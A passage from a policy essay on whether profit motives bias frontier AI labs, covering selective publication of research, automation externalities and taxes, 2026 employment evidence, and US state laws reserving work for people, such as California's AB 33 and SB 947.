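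Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge. Publishing information that helps rivals build better models faster would cost Anthropic money and, if the company is right about the risks, endanger the public. Either motive could explain a redaction, so readers can't tell from the redaction alone which one led to it. Decisions in which the two motives conflict are more informative. A company that withholds a profitable model because it could help hackers gives up revenue for safety, as Anthropic says it did with Mythos. Publishing a safety method that rivals could copy would be another example. A company that cites security only when secrecy is also profitable deserves less trust.

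A company that withholds evidence only because it worries about competitors and criminals should be willing to show it in confidence to a regulator or an evaluator. Anthropic did this with METR, which supports the company's explanation for withholding the evidence.

The records of a company's publication reviews would provide a more systematic test. Suppose a research team finishes 20 studies, ten with results that favour the company and ten with results that do not. Managers approve nine of the favourable studies and three of the others:

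approval rate, favourable results: 9 / 10 = 90%

approval rate, unfavourable results: 3 / 10 = 30%

share of published studies that are favourable: 9 / (9 + 3) = 75%

Readers would think that three-quarters of the evidence favoured the company, when only half did. A genuine security review should reject studies for the dangerous details they contain, whether or not the results are flattering. If an auditor found such a large gap between flattering and unflattering studies on similar subjects, security would be an unlikely explanation. The auditor would need a list of every study that researchers had started or submitted, including those that managers asked them to drop. Companies could provide this list in confidence without publishing the studies.

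### Company money for outside research

A company that wants credible research on its products can pay outsiders to do it. Anthropic has committed $200 million to economic research. At an assumed $100,000 per study, that would fund 2,000 studies, enough to influence which questions economists ask about AI. Many of these studies might not happen otherwise, and universities could use the money. But Anthropic has a stake in the results, because findings about AI and jobs may affect how governments tax or regulate the company.

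Such grants can produce sponsorship bias in several ways, and each needs a different safeguard. A company that can block a paper can suppress unfavorable results, so the contract should give researchers the right to publish whatever they find. The company could still have a short period to remove private data and point out errors. Anthropic accepted such terms when it let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR study conversations with Claude.

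The right to publish does not help if researchers choose a flattering analysis themselves. Suppose an economist measures the effect of an AI tool on wages, hours, hiring, output and job satisfaction. If the tool does nothing, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent effect is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Preregistration makes selective reporting harder to hide. Researchers publicly record their main question and how they will answer it before they see the results. If they planned to measure wages but their paper reports only job satisfaction, readers can see the change. Readers can also see which planned studies were never published.

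Medicine offers some evidence that preregistration matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by a US government institute. Registration became standard for these trials in 2000. Of the 30 published before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other changes in medicine may have contributed to the drop, but the result suggests that researchers without a company sponsor can also find what they hope to find.

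Neither safeguard stops a company from funding only economists who already expect AI to be good for workers. To prevent this, the company could give the money to an independent body that picks projects by expert review, with no company employee on the panel. A lottery among the applications that pass the review would reduce favouritism further. The company should also commit the money many years in advance, because economists who have to ask it for a new grant every year might avoid annoying it even if their contracts let them publish anything.

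The company would still choose the general subject and, in many cases, control the data. Meta's research with outside academics on the 2020 US election shows why this matters. The academics took no money from Meta, preregistered their studies and had the final say over their papers. But Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023. The academics relied on Meta's employees to process the data and tell them what data existed, so they could not ask about records they did not know Meta had.

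## Do profit motives weaken support for limits on automation?

Governments could respond to AI's effect on jobs by reserving certain decisions for people, taxing companies that replace staff with AI, or slowing the introduction of AI in some occupations. Critics expect frontier labs to oppose such limits because the labs make money when machines do the work. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) make a version of this argument in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, comparing leading AI companies to rent-seekers, the economists' term for people who gain through political influence at the public's expense. They also urge AI safety researchers to treat the loss of meaningful work as a safety problem.

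The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A lab earns more as machines do more of the work.
2. Some of the cost of handing work to machines falls on people other than the lab and its customers.
3. Limits on which work machines may do reduce the lab's revenue.
4. A lab that depends on private capital puts its revenue ahead of costs that fall on others.
5. Such a lab will therefore resist those limits, even when they would benefit society as a whole.

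People who make this argument often leave the fourth premise unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. If the second premise is false, labs may still resist limits, but the public has little reason to mind.

### Selling AI and replacing staff with it

Labs sell AI, and their customers decide whether to replace staff with it. A lab earns money whenever people use its models, whether or not anyone loses a job. Suppose a company employs ten analysts who each cost $100,000 a year. If AI can replace one of them, the company will pay up to $100,000 a year for it. If AI instead helps all ten do 10% more work, it is also worth up to $100,000 a year, as long as the company has a use for the extra analysis.

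Replacing workers becomes more profitable as AI improves. A system that could replace all ten analysts would be worth up to $1 million a year to the company. A system that helps them would be worth that much only if it doubled their output and the company could sell everything they produced. So labs gain when machines do more work, though much of that gain could come from helping workers.

### The AI layoff trap

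The clearest model of how automation can impose costs on others is about the companies that buy AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A company that lays people off saves on wages, but those people then spend less, and most of the lost spending would have gone to other companies.

In the model, several identical firms each choose how much of their work to automate. The values in the table are invented for illustration.

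| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing firms | 10 |
| w | Cost of having a worker do one task | 100 |
| c | Cost of having AI do it | 90 |
| s = w − c | Saving from automating the task | 10 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the industry's goods | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace | 0.4 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Spending the industry loses for each automated task | 30 |

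When a firm automates a task, the worker loses 100 in wages and recovers 40, so their income falls by 60. Half of that would have gone to the industry, which therefore loses 30 in sales. All the firms make the same amount and sell it at the same price, so each receives an equal share of what customers spend. The firm that automated the task bears only a tenth of the loss but keeps the whole saving:

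gain to the firm = s − ℓ/N = 10 − 30/10 = 7

loss to the other nine firms = 9 × 3 = 27

result for all ten = s − ℓ = 10 − 30 = −20

If each firm has one such task, its profit changes as follows:

| Other firms that automate | Firm keeps its worker | Firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | −9 | −2 |
| 9 | −27 | −20 |

A firm does better by 7 if it automates, whatever the others do. So all ten automate and each loses 20, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Even though the firms can foresee this, none has a reason to hold back alone.

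Competition, rather than the profit motive alone, causes the excess automation. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of 30 and keep its worker. With two firms, each would bear 15 and also keep its worker. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect automation to be most excessive in industries with many small competitors, such as customer support, rather than among dominant technology companies.

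The example may overstate the problem, because AI costs nearly as much as the worker. If AI cost 30 instead of 90, each automated task would save 70 and leave the ten firms together 40 better off after lost sales, though they might still automate too much.

To show this, the model includes a cost of fitting AI into the business, which rises with each further task. If α is the share of tasks a firm automates and k measures how quickly this cost rises, the next task costs kα to integrate. A firm stops when that cost equals its own gain, but the group would do best to stop earlier:

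share each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

share that is best for all firms = (s − ℓ) / k

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, workers spend half their income in the industry, and 30% of lost wages are replaced. If the wage is 100, the saving is 70 and the lost spending is 35. With ten firms and k = 100, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although automating 35% would maximise their combined profits.

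### Why the remedy is a tax and not a basic income

The standard remedy for an externality is a tax equal to the cost that a decision imposes on others. In the ten-firm example, that is the 27 in sales that the other nine firms lose:

tax per automated task = ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 30 × 0.9 = 27

gain to a firm that automates = 10 − 3 − 27 = −20

A tax of just over 7 would also stop these firms, but the full rate better separates harmful automation from useful automation. If the saving were 40, the group would gain 10 from automating the task. A firm would have 40 − 3 − 27 = 10 left after the tax, so it would go ahead.

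A universal basic income, by contrast, doesn't change the firm's choice. Suppose the payments raise every firm's revenue by 5, whether or not it automates. If no other firm automates, a firm still gains 7 by automating. An ordinary tax on profits doesn't remove this incentive either, because at a rate of 20% the firm still keeps 5.6 of the 7.

Payments that go only to people who lose their jobs do reduce the problem. If wage insurance raised the share of lost income replaced from 40% to 80%, each automated task would cost the industry 10 in sales instead of 30. The ten firms would break even, and the correct tax would fall from 27 to 9. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also suggest spending the tax revenue on retraining, which could reduce the need for the tax over time.

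Sharing profits with workers would help somewhat, because they would spend part of the money in the industry. But even if the ten firms had to give workers all their profits, a firm that automated would bear only about 5.5 of the 30 in lost sales, less than the 10 it would save. An agreement among the firms not to automate would fail because each could gain 7 by breaking it, and the others would struggle to tell whether it had.

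To charge the tax, the government would have to measure how much work each firm had automated, and firms could avoid it by moving that work abroad. If AI raises output, firms will automate partly to take customers from one another, so the correct tax is higher. If AI becomes so cheap that replacing nearly everyone maximises even the firms' combined profits, there is no excess automation for the tax to correct. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would then prefer a basic income paid for by a tax on profits.

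### Which assumptions carry the result

The result holds only if people who lose their jobs do not fully recover their income, and it reverses if they move to better-paid work. Suppose new jobs replace 120% of their lost wages, perhaps because AI creates skilled work in data centres and energy. Each automated task then adds 10 to the industry's sales, but the firm that automates receives only 1 of that 10. Firms would automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely for now, because past studies found that laid-off workers suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

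Business owners must also spend less of their extra income in the industry than workers would have. This is plausible for shops and makers of everyday goods, since rich people tend to save extra money or spend it on luxuries.

The assumption most open to challenge is that nothing else in the economy makes up for the lost spending. When owners save more, interest rates normally fall, which encourages other people to borrow and invest. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this would remove the case for their tax in an economy without frictions. They argue that the spending is not fully replaced when interest rates are already close to zero, or when people who lose their jobs cannot borrow. Their model has only one industry and one period, so it cannot show how often either condition holds.

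Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find the same externality in a model of the whole economy. Each firm automates to cut its costs and ignores the sales that other firms lose. If the central bank does nothing, spending and investment can fall so far that output drops even as productivity rises. If the bank does enough to maintain full employment, the same technology produces a boom, and workers eventually consume more than before.

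The central bank may find that difficult. At first, automation lowers the demand for workers, so full employment requires lower real wages. Because employers seldom cut pay directly, this happens through inflation. Later, weak consumer spending may require an interest rate below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend subsidies for employment or lower taxes on labour, which make workers cheaper to keep without making AI more expensive. They say they are not predicting a slump or claiming it is the most likely outcome.

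### Lost training and political knowledge

Automation can also cause harm unrelated to lost sales. Junior lawyers learn their profession partly by reviewing contracts. A law firm that gives this work to AI saves money now, but the profession will later have fewer experienced lawyers. One firm has little reason to prevent this, since lawyers it trains may leave for a competitor.

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models this problem and concludes that a tax on all AI could make it worse, because AI replaces junior staff in some tasks but also helps managers create new tasks from which juniors can learn. The paper proposes taxing only the profits from automating existing work and subsidising the creation of new tasks at the same rate. Unlike a tax on all profits, this changes which use of AI is most profitable.

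*The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) considers a harm to democracy. At a port, customs inspectors know about inspections, while coordinators understand how inspections, ships and railways fit together, so coordinators can better judge a proposal to expand the port. If more voters can tell good policies from bad ones, politicians have more reason to design good ones. Everyone benefits from this, but no employer pays workers for it.

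Suppose a port company has enough AI to free either 101 hours of coordination work or 100 hours of inspection work. It will automate coordination to save the extra hour. Even if every displaced worker finds another job, more people will then work in narrow jobs and fewer will understand the whole system. A planner who cared about voters' knowledge as well as output would give up the extra hour and automate inspection instead.

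Bonomi proves that the company and the planner will disagree in this way if coordinators understand policy better than specialists, the AI can save nearly as much labour in either role, and the policies benefit everyone equally. If automating coordination saved 150 hours instead of 101, the planner might agree with the company. The planner in this model uses just as much AI as the company, so the result supports protecting certain kinds of work rather than slowing automation in general.

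Some evidence links work to political knowledge. In a Dutch survey, people answered questions about family policy more accurately when their jobs had given them relevant knowledge. Bonomi notes that this does not show the jobs caused the difference, and the survey did not test whether politicians respond to it.

### Employment evidence in 2026

Companies have begun to attribute layoffs to AI. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. But according to figures that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas quote, employers cited AI in only about 55,000 of the more than one million job cuts they announced in the United States in 2025. Even that number may be too high, because investors may prefer AI to weak sales as an explanation for layoffs.

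*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence, using payroll records covering millions of workers. It found no sign of widespread job losses up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. This gap had widened steadily over the previous year. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

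This figure compares two groups, so it does not mean that AI eliminated 19% of young people's jobs. If employment in less exposed occupations rose from 100 to 105, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 85. Some of the missing workers might have taken jobs in less exposed occupations.

AI may not explain the whole gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other studies have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so it cannot have caused a decline that began much earlier.

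Research on freelancers offers more direct evidence about AI. Hazra and colleagues cite a study finding that, after ChatGPT's release, online job posts for automation-prone work such as writing and coding fell 21% relative to posts for manual work. Clients can stop hiring freelancers without laying anyone off, so AI may affect freelance work sooner than ordinary employment.

Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in France, conducted between February and April. Among those with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, but only 31% of these users had already seen productivity gains. The main obstacle to using AI more was a lack of suitable uses, according to 38% of firms. The firms nevertheless expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

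The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) is more cautious. It concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's overall effect on employment, because adoption remains modest and too little time has passed. The first redundancies that employers attributed to AI were mainly in finance and information technology.

The American figures suggest that AI may already be making it harder for young people to start certain careers, the harm Afrouzi and colleagues describe. The evidence for a general loss of consumer demand is much weaker. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would expect mass layoffs together with falling profits, and they say displacement has not been large enough for that. They describe their result as a weakness in how markets work, not as evidence of a current crisis.

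### How much a limit would cost a lab

An automation tax would affect labs and their customers differently. Suppose the 90 that each firm in the ten-firm example pays per automated task goes to a single lab. If every firm automates one task, the lab earns 900, the firms together lose 200, and their former workers lose 600 in income. A tax of 27 per task would stop the firms from automating at that price, sparing them the loss of 200 but eliminating the lab's 900.

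The lab could win these customers back by cutting its price to just under 70. Each firm would then save slightly more than 30, enough to cover the tax and its share of the lost sales. The lab would earn almost 700 instead of 900. The lab therefore has a reason to oppose the tax, even though its customers as a group have a reason to support it.

Other limits could cost a lab much less. If an insurer uses AI to draft decisions on 1,000 claims and a new rule requires an employee to approve each one, the lab still sells 1,000 drafts. The insurer saves less money, so it may use AI for fewer kinds of claims. But it may also trust AI with harder claims if a person checks the result.

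A ban on one use also costs a lab less when computing power is scarce, as OpenAI said it was in 2025. If a lab sells all its capacity to hospitals at $10 a unit and law firms would pay $9, a ban on hospital use costs it only $1 a unit. Once new data centres give the lab spare capacity, the same ban could cost it nearly the full $10. Labs that have promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power therefore have more reason to worry about limits that reduce total demand than about limits on a single occupation.

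### A lab that cares about workers

A lab's managers might accept less revenue to protect workers. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, calculate how a company with that motive would price its AI. Their model has a single seller whose AI can do the same work as people in a given occupation. These workers must compete with the AI's price, so a higher price slows both the spread of AI and the fall in wages.

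The calculation extends a standard rule for a monopolist's price:

(P − MC) / P = M / ε

P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε measures how strongly customers react to price. M is 1 for a company that cares only about profit. A wish to make AI widely available lowers M, while a wish to avoid disrupting workers' lives raises it. If a unit costs 50 to supply and ε is 4, the prices are:

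| Motive | M | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1 | 67 |
| Profit and wide access | 0.5 | 57 |
| Profit and stable jobs | 1.2 | 71 |

Lehr and Restrepo applied the model to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI could do the work at half of workers' current cost. A company interested only in profit would initially charge 32% above its costs. One that also valued stable jobs would charge more, especially for AI that replaced low-paid workers, which would slow automation at first. As people moved into other occupations, this company would have fewer workers to protect and would eventually behave like any other profit-seeking company.

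A lab might also slow down out of self-interest, since sudden job losses could cause public anger and lead to stricter laws. Lehr and Restrepo mention this motive but do not claim to know what the heads of AI companies want. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which is relevant because the paper concludes that taxing AI would probably do more harm than good.

Their reason is that a monopolist already sells less AI than would be best for society. This is compatible with *The AI Layoff Trap* because the two models describe different parts of the same market. A lab that charges 27 above its costs discourages its customers from automating as much as a tax of 27 would, except that the lab keeps the money. Adding a tax to this markup could prevent useful automation. The case for a tax becomes stronger if competition between labs removes the markup.

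Lehr and Restrepo find something similar when they add more sellers. Prices fall, access becomes less of a concern, and protecting workers becomes the main reason to depart from the profit-maximising price. The version with competition is probably more realistic, since several labs are cutting prices in 2026 and open models are close behind them. A lab in that market is also less able to slow down alone, though it might accept a limit that applied to every lab.

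### Lower prices, protected jobs and public employers

Opponents of limits argue that automation makes goods cheaper and creates new work. The layoff model partly supports them. Its firms produce as much after automating as before, so when customers spend less, the price falls until everything sells. The firms lose 30 in revenue, but their customers pay 30 less for the same quantity of goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up money rather than goods, and they acknowledge that this understates what consumers gain when AI is more productive. Society therefore probably loses less than the firms do, unless weak sales lead firms to cut production, as in the slump that Fornaro and Wolf describe.

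But real companies may not pass on their savings. The French firms in the Banque de France survey do not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. Competition might force them to cut prices, but if it doesn't, more of the benefit will go to their owners. New jobs may also come too late, or in the wrong places, for the people who lose their old ones.

Limits on automation can also protect people who are already well off. If only a qualified accountant may prepare a tax return, accountants keep their fees and everyone else pays more. Even protecting low-paid jobs is an imprecise way to help the poor. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the average American cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, because many cashiers live with someone who earns more. Many of the poorest households have no earnings to protect. This is a good reason to prefer wage insurance to a ban,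 but wage insurance does not help young workers who never get the job in which they would have learned their trade.

Public ownership would not necessarily make anyone more willing to limit automation. Lehr and Restrepo compare the companies in their model with a planner who controls the supply of AI and cares about both welfare and stable jobs. The planner would initially set prices about 7% above cost for AI that replaced the lowest-paid workers and less than 1% above cost for AI that replaced the highest-paid. Later it would charge no markup. People would therefore use more AI than if a profit-seeking monopolist supplied it.

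A public employer also wants to save money, though a government bears more of the cost of a layoff than a private firm does. Suppose a ministry replaces a clerk who costs 100 with AI that costs 90. If the clerk stays unemployed, the government might lose 25 in taxes and pay 30 in benefits, so it loses 45 overall. But the manager who makes the decision may see only the saving of 10 in the ministry's own budget. That manager has the same incentive to automate as a private firm, unless the finance ministry charges the lost taxes and the benefits to the ministry that made the cut.

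## Laws that keep work for people, and what AI companies say about them

Several American states now reserve some work for people. Illinois and Nevada forbid organisations to replace certain mental health workers with AI, California requires a person to check automated dismissals, and New York protects the duties of most public employees. The best-documented dispute over such a limit concerned driverless delivery vehicles. The companies that opposed the limit were mainly the vehicles' makers, so the dispute is weaker evidence about frontier labs than it first seems.

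### Bans on replacing people

In 2025, Illinois banned replacing mental health workers and community college teachers with AI, and Nevada did the same for mental health counsellors in schools, according to *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (Khan and Bernhardt, 2025). Therapists in Illinois may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. More states acted in 2026. Rhode Island now forbids AI to replace therapeutic functions but lets it support care, according to *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026). California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* (PYMNTS).

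These bans protect patients as well as jobs. Pennsylvania's complaint that a Character.AI chatbot had posed as a licensed psychiatrist shows the kind of harm legislators had in mind. Frontier labs lose little business because of the bans. A company whose only product is a therapy chatbot could lose it, but a lab can still sell a general assistant to the public and note-taking software to therapists. Khan and Bernhardt name no lab that fought the bans, and labs had little reason to fight them.

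Limits on AI in larger occupations would be a harder test. Legislators have proposed similar protection for nurses, translators, court reporters and retail workers, and a Texas bill would have kept AI from replacing or supplementing teachers in the classroom. Most of these proposals have not become law.

### AB 33: a person in every delivery vehicle

California's legislature has tried three times to keep people in self-driving commercial vehicles. Bills passed in 2023 and 2024 would have required a trained operator in any autonomous vehicle of more than about 4.5 tonnes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In his 2024 message, he wrote that California was the only state actively prohibiting heavy driverless vehicles, and that the legislature had not accepted the changes his office suggested (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Transportation, 2025).

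Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, the Assembly member behind both bills, tried a different approach in 2025 with AB 33. It would have required a human safety operator on board autonomous vehicles of any size, but only when they delivered commercial goods to a home, or to a business for its own use or for retail sale. Driverless trucks could still have carried goods between warehouses. The final version set a fine of $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for each later one. It also told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to study the rule's effects on safety and jobs and recommend whether to keep it.

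The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored AB 33 with the Teamsters, called the bill "technologically neutral" because companies could still use self-driving vehicles. The hypothetical hourly costs below show why companies disagreed.

| Arrangement | Van | Self-driving system | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary van with a driver | $12 | $0 | $30 | $42 |
| Driverless van | $12 | $8 | $0 | $20 |
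| Self-driving van with an operator on board | $12 | $8 | $30 | $50 |
| Self-driving van, one remote assistant for every three vans | $12 | $8 | $10 | $30 |

A company saves $22 an hour by removing the driver, but pays $8 an hour more than before if it buys the system and has to keep an operator. The company won't buy the system unless it prevents enough crashes to be worth $8 an hour, so the rule would have worked almost like a ban.

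Requiring remote staff leaves the company more of the saving. SB 1246, a 2026 California bill on driverless taxis, would require companies to employ at least one remote assistant or driver in the United States for every three vehicles, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). At the costs in the table, a similar rule for vans would leave the company $12 of its $22 saving and keep a third of the drivers' jobs as remote work.

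### Who opposed AB 33

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) published the names of the bill's registered supporters and opponents. Most supporters were unions, joined by consumer groups, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors and the state's new-car dealers. The opponents were more varied:

| Type of opponent | Examples |
|---|---|
| Driverless-vehicle developers | Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Nuro, Aurora, Kodiak, Gatik |
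| Technology and vehicle trade associations | TechNet, Chamber of Progress, Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association |
| Employers' associations | California Chamber of Commerce, California Grocers Association, National Federation of Independent Business |
| Other organisations | National Federation of the Blind of California, Contra Costa Transportation Authority |
| Frontier labs | None by name |

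OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list. But Waymo belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind, and Zoox belongs to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. So some companies that finance frontier labs did oppose this limit, through businesses it would have hurt directly. The trade associations' opposition is weaker evidence about labs, because an association can take a position that some members do not share or have never considered.

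Both sides argued mostly about safety. Aguiar-Curry pointed to driverless cars that had collided with other vehicles, blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. She also warned that up to 3 million transport-related jobs were at risk. The Labor Federation's count of just over half a million Californians who drive for a living is a better guide to what was at stake, though AB 33 would have protected only those who deliver goods.

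Opponents replied that human drivers are dangerous. More than 4,000 people died on California's roads in 2023, and driverless vehicles do not drink, text or fall asleep. The industry's main association said its members had driven 70 million autonomous miles and built a significant safety record. But at the Assembly committee's figure of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about 0.7 deaths over that distance, so even a perfect record would have shown little about the risk of death. It would have shown more about the risk of injury, because human drivers would have caused about 54 injuries over the same distance. Driverless fleets have driven much farther since then, so legislators debating the bill today could judge the safety claim better.

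The committee also asked why the state should stop driverless vehicles from carrying parcels when it lets them carry people, a "far more precious cargo". The distinction would be hard to justify if safety were the only aim. Aguiar-Curry could answer that deliveries would put many more driverless vehicles on residential streets, but the exemption for taxis suggests that protecting delivery jobs was at least as important as safety.

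### How AB 33 ended, and what other states did

AB 33 won every recorded vote. The Assembly passed it 57–7 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it 10–3 and 5–2. On 9 September, Senator Gonzalez, who had voted for it in committee, had it moved to the inactive file, the last action listed in LegiScan's *CA AB33*. The two-year session ended on 1 September 2026, according to Seyfarth's *California Legislative Update* (2026), so the bill appears to have died without a vote of the full Senate. Lobbying may have contributed, and so may the prospect of a third veto, but the votes don't show which did.

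California's DMV, however, began to allow tests of heavy driverless trucks in April 2026, and Kodiak, one of AB 33's registered opponents, received the first permit in August (Herger, 2026, *US Drivers' Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*). Under the rules the DMV had proposed a year earlier, a company would have to drive 500,000 miles with an operator on board before testing without one, and another 500,000 before charging customers. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026) reports that the Teamsters are suing the department over the new rules.

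Colorado Governor Jared Polis vetoed a similar bill in 2025, arguing that it would hold back innovation and make roads less safe because most accidents result from driver error. Nate McCarty, a truck driver for 22 years, told CBS News that this argument lumped professionals with everyone else on the road, even though professionals have a very safe record (*Coloradans could vote on requiring human operators in autonomous trucks*). The legislature sent Polis another version in May 2026, limited to trucks over 26,000 pounds (about 12 tonnes). Land Line's *States move to slam brakes on self-driving trucks* reports that Alaska's House passed a comparable bill, while Missouri's Senate let a bill permitting fully driverless trucks lapse after unions objected.

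Newsom and Polis, both Democrats, rejected bills that unions wanted and their own party's legislators had passed. A governor answers for the whole state's economy and may fear losing an industry to Texas or Arizona. That concern would remain even if driverless-vehicle companies did no lobbying.

### Human review of dismissals

California's No Robo Bosses Act regulates managers' use of AI. The first version, SB 7, would have covered nearly every decision about employees and contractors, from hiring to promotion. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, calling its restrictions "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

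Employers' lawyers had raised similar objections. In Morse (2025), *Congress just backed off an AI regulation moratorium*, they warned that companies would have to audit their software, notify staff and keep records, and that small businesses would learn what the law meant only when someone sued them. Newsom also argued that planned rules from the state's privacy agency already covered part of the problem. Khan and Bernhardt report that the agency had weakened those rules considerably after technology companies opposed them. The companies' lobbying may therefore have left workers with less protection than Newsom's argument implied.

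He signed a narrower version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the evidence does not support the system's output, the employer may not use that output, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026).

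SB 947 limits how employers dismiss people but not how much work they automate. A company can still replace a whole department with AI if a manager makes the decision. A related law, SB 951, only adds to the notice employers must already give before mass layoffs. From January 2027, the notice must also state which jobs they are automating and with what kind of technology, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

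### Does human review work?

Khan, who supports stronger protection for workers, describes widespread doubts about human review. One critic she cites calls it "procedural theater". A manager who sees a computer's recommendation may approve it out of trust, haste or fear of having to explain a disagreement. The manager can also take the blame for the system's errors, a position the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

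Suppose a system recommends dismissing 100 employees and is wrong about 20 of them. A manager who reads only the system's summary might catch two of the mistakes. A manager who has to check each employee's work and speak to a witness might catch 15. Both count as human review, but the second protects more people and takes far longer.

SB 947 requires something closer to the careful version, but it has weaknesses. It does not define "primarily", so an employer can claim that the system was one factor among several. The civil penalty is only $500, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). If a proper check takes three hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $180, while an employer with a one-in-ten chance of being caught skipping it would expect to pay $50 in penalties. The state's labour commissioner can also seek the employee's reinstatement, which is a stronger deterrent.

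Laws can give workers more control than this. Khan describes bills that would let nurses, journalists or operators of critical infrastructure override an AI system. An early draft of a California bill would also have banned performance targets that push workers to accept the AI system's recommendations. Such rules directly address the pressure to approve whatever the system suggests, but they also reduce the savings that led the employer to buy it.

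### New York's protection for public employees

New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) restricts automation more than any of the laws described so far. A public employer may not use an AI system to displace employees, and may not transfer employees' current duties to one, even if nobody loses a job or pay. The act now covers state agencies, public universities, school districts, counties, cities, towns and villages. It expires in July 2028.

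According to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, the law began as a 2023 bill that would have made agencies disclose their automated systems, assess their effects and keep people in charge of important decisions. The bill had no employment rules until legislators added them in June 2024, three days before passing it. Legislators then repealed the requirements for impact assessments and human review, restored them in 2025 and repealed them again in February 2026, both times before the requirements took effect. Over the same period, they extended the job protections to more employers but dropped an early ban on giving AI future duties that employees would ordinarily perform.

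The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, sees this as a victory for public-sector unions at citizens' expense. The unions have provided good evidence for that view. The Professional Staff Congress, which represents university staff, says it worked closely with legislators on the wording of the expansion and describes the result as job protection. Each public employee gains a lot from such a law, while any delay or extra tax is spread across millions of residents, who have little reason to organise against it. The repeals also removed rules that would have protected those residents from bad automated decisions. However, Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders negotiated the changes in private, so the unions may not have asked for the repeals.

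The institute's estimate of the cost is less convincing. The institute cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 14%, and a British trial in which civil servants said an assistant saved them 26 minutes a day. In both cases AI helped employees who kept their jobs and their duties. New York's restriction applies only to systems that make a prediction, recommendation or decision directly affecting the public, and it excludes basic automation. A clerk who uses AI to draft a letter and remains responsible for it might well be within the law.

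The institute accepts that this reading is possible but expects cautious managers to avoid AI anyway, because nobody has defined terms such as "displacement" and a mistake could bring a union complaint. That is plausible, though it has found no formal dispute under the act so far. The greatest drawback would be for work that AI could do entirely by itself, such as sorting applications. An agency could not give that work to AI even when the clerk who did it retired, which makes the law a poor way to manage a gradual change.

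### The campaign to override state laws

Congress could cancel many of these laws at once. In 2025 Republicans proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the plan from a budget bill in July. Angelo (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* that President Trump signed an executive order against burdensome state AI rules in December 2025 and sent Congress a framework in March 2026 that would discourage strong state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states have continued to legislate. Newsom signed 13 AI bills on the day he approved SB 947.

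The frontier labs disagree about state AI laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from differing state rules. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, arguing that it was too blunt when AI was changing so fast. The dispute has since moved into election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours a single national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

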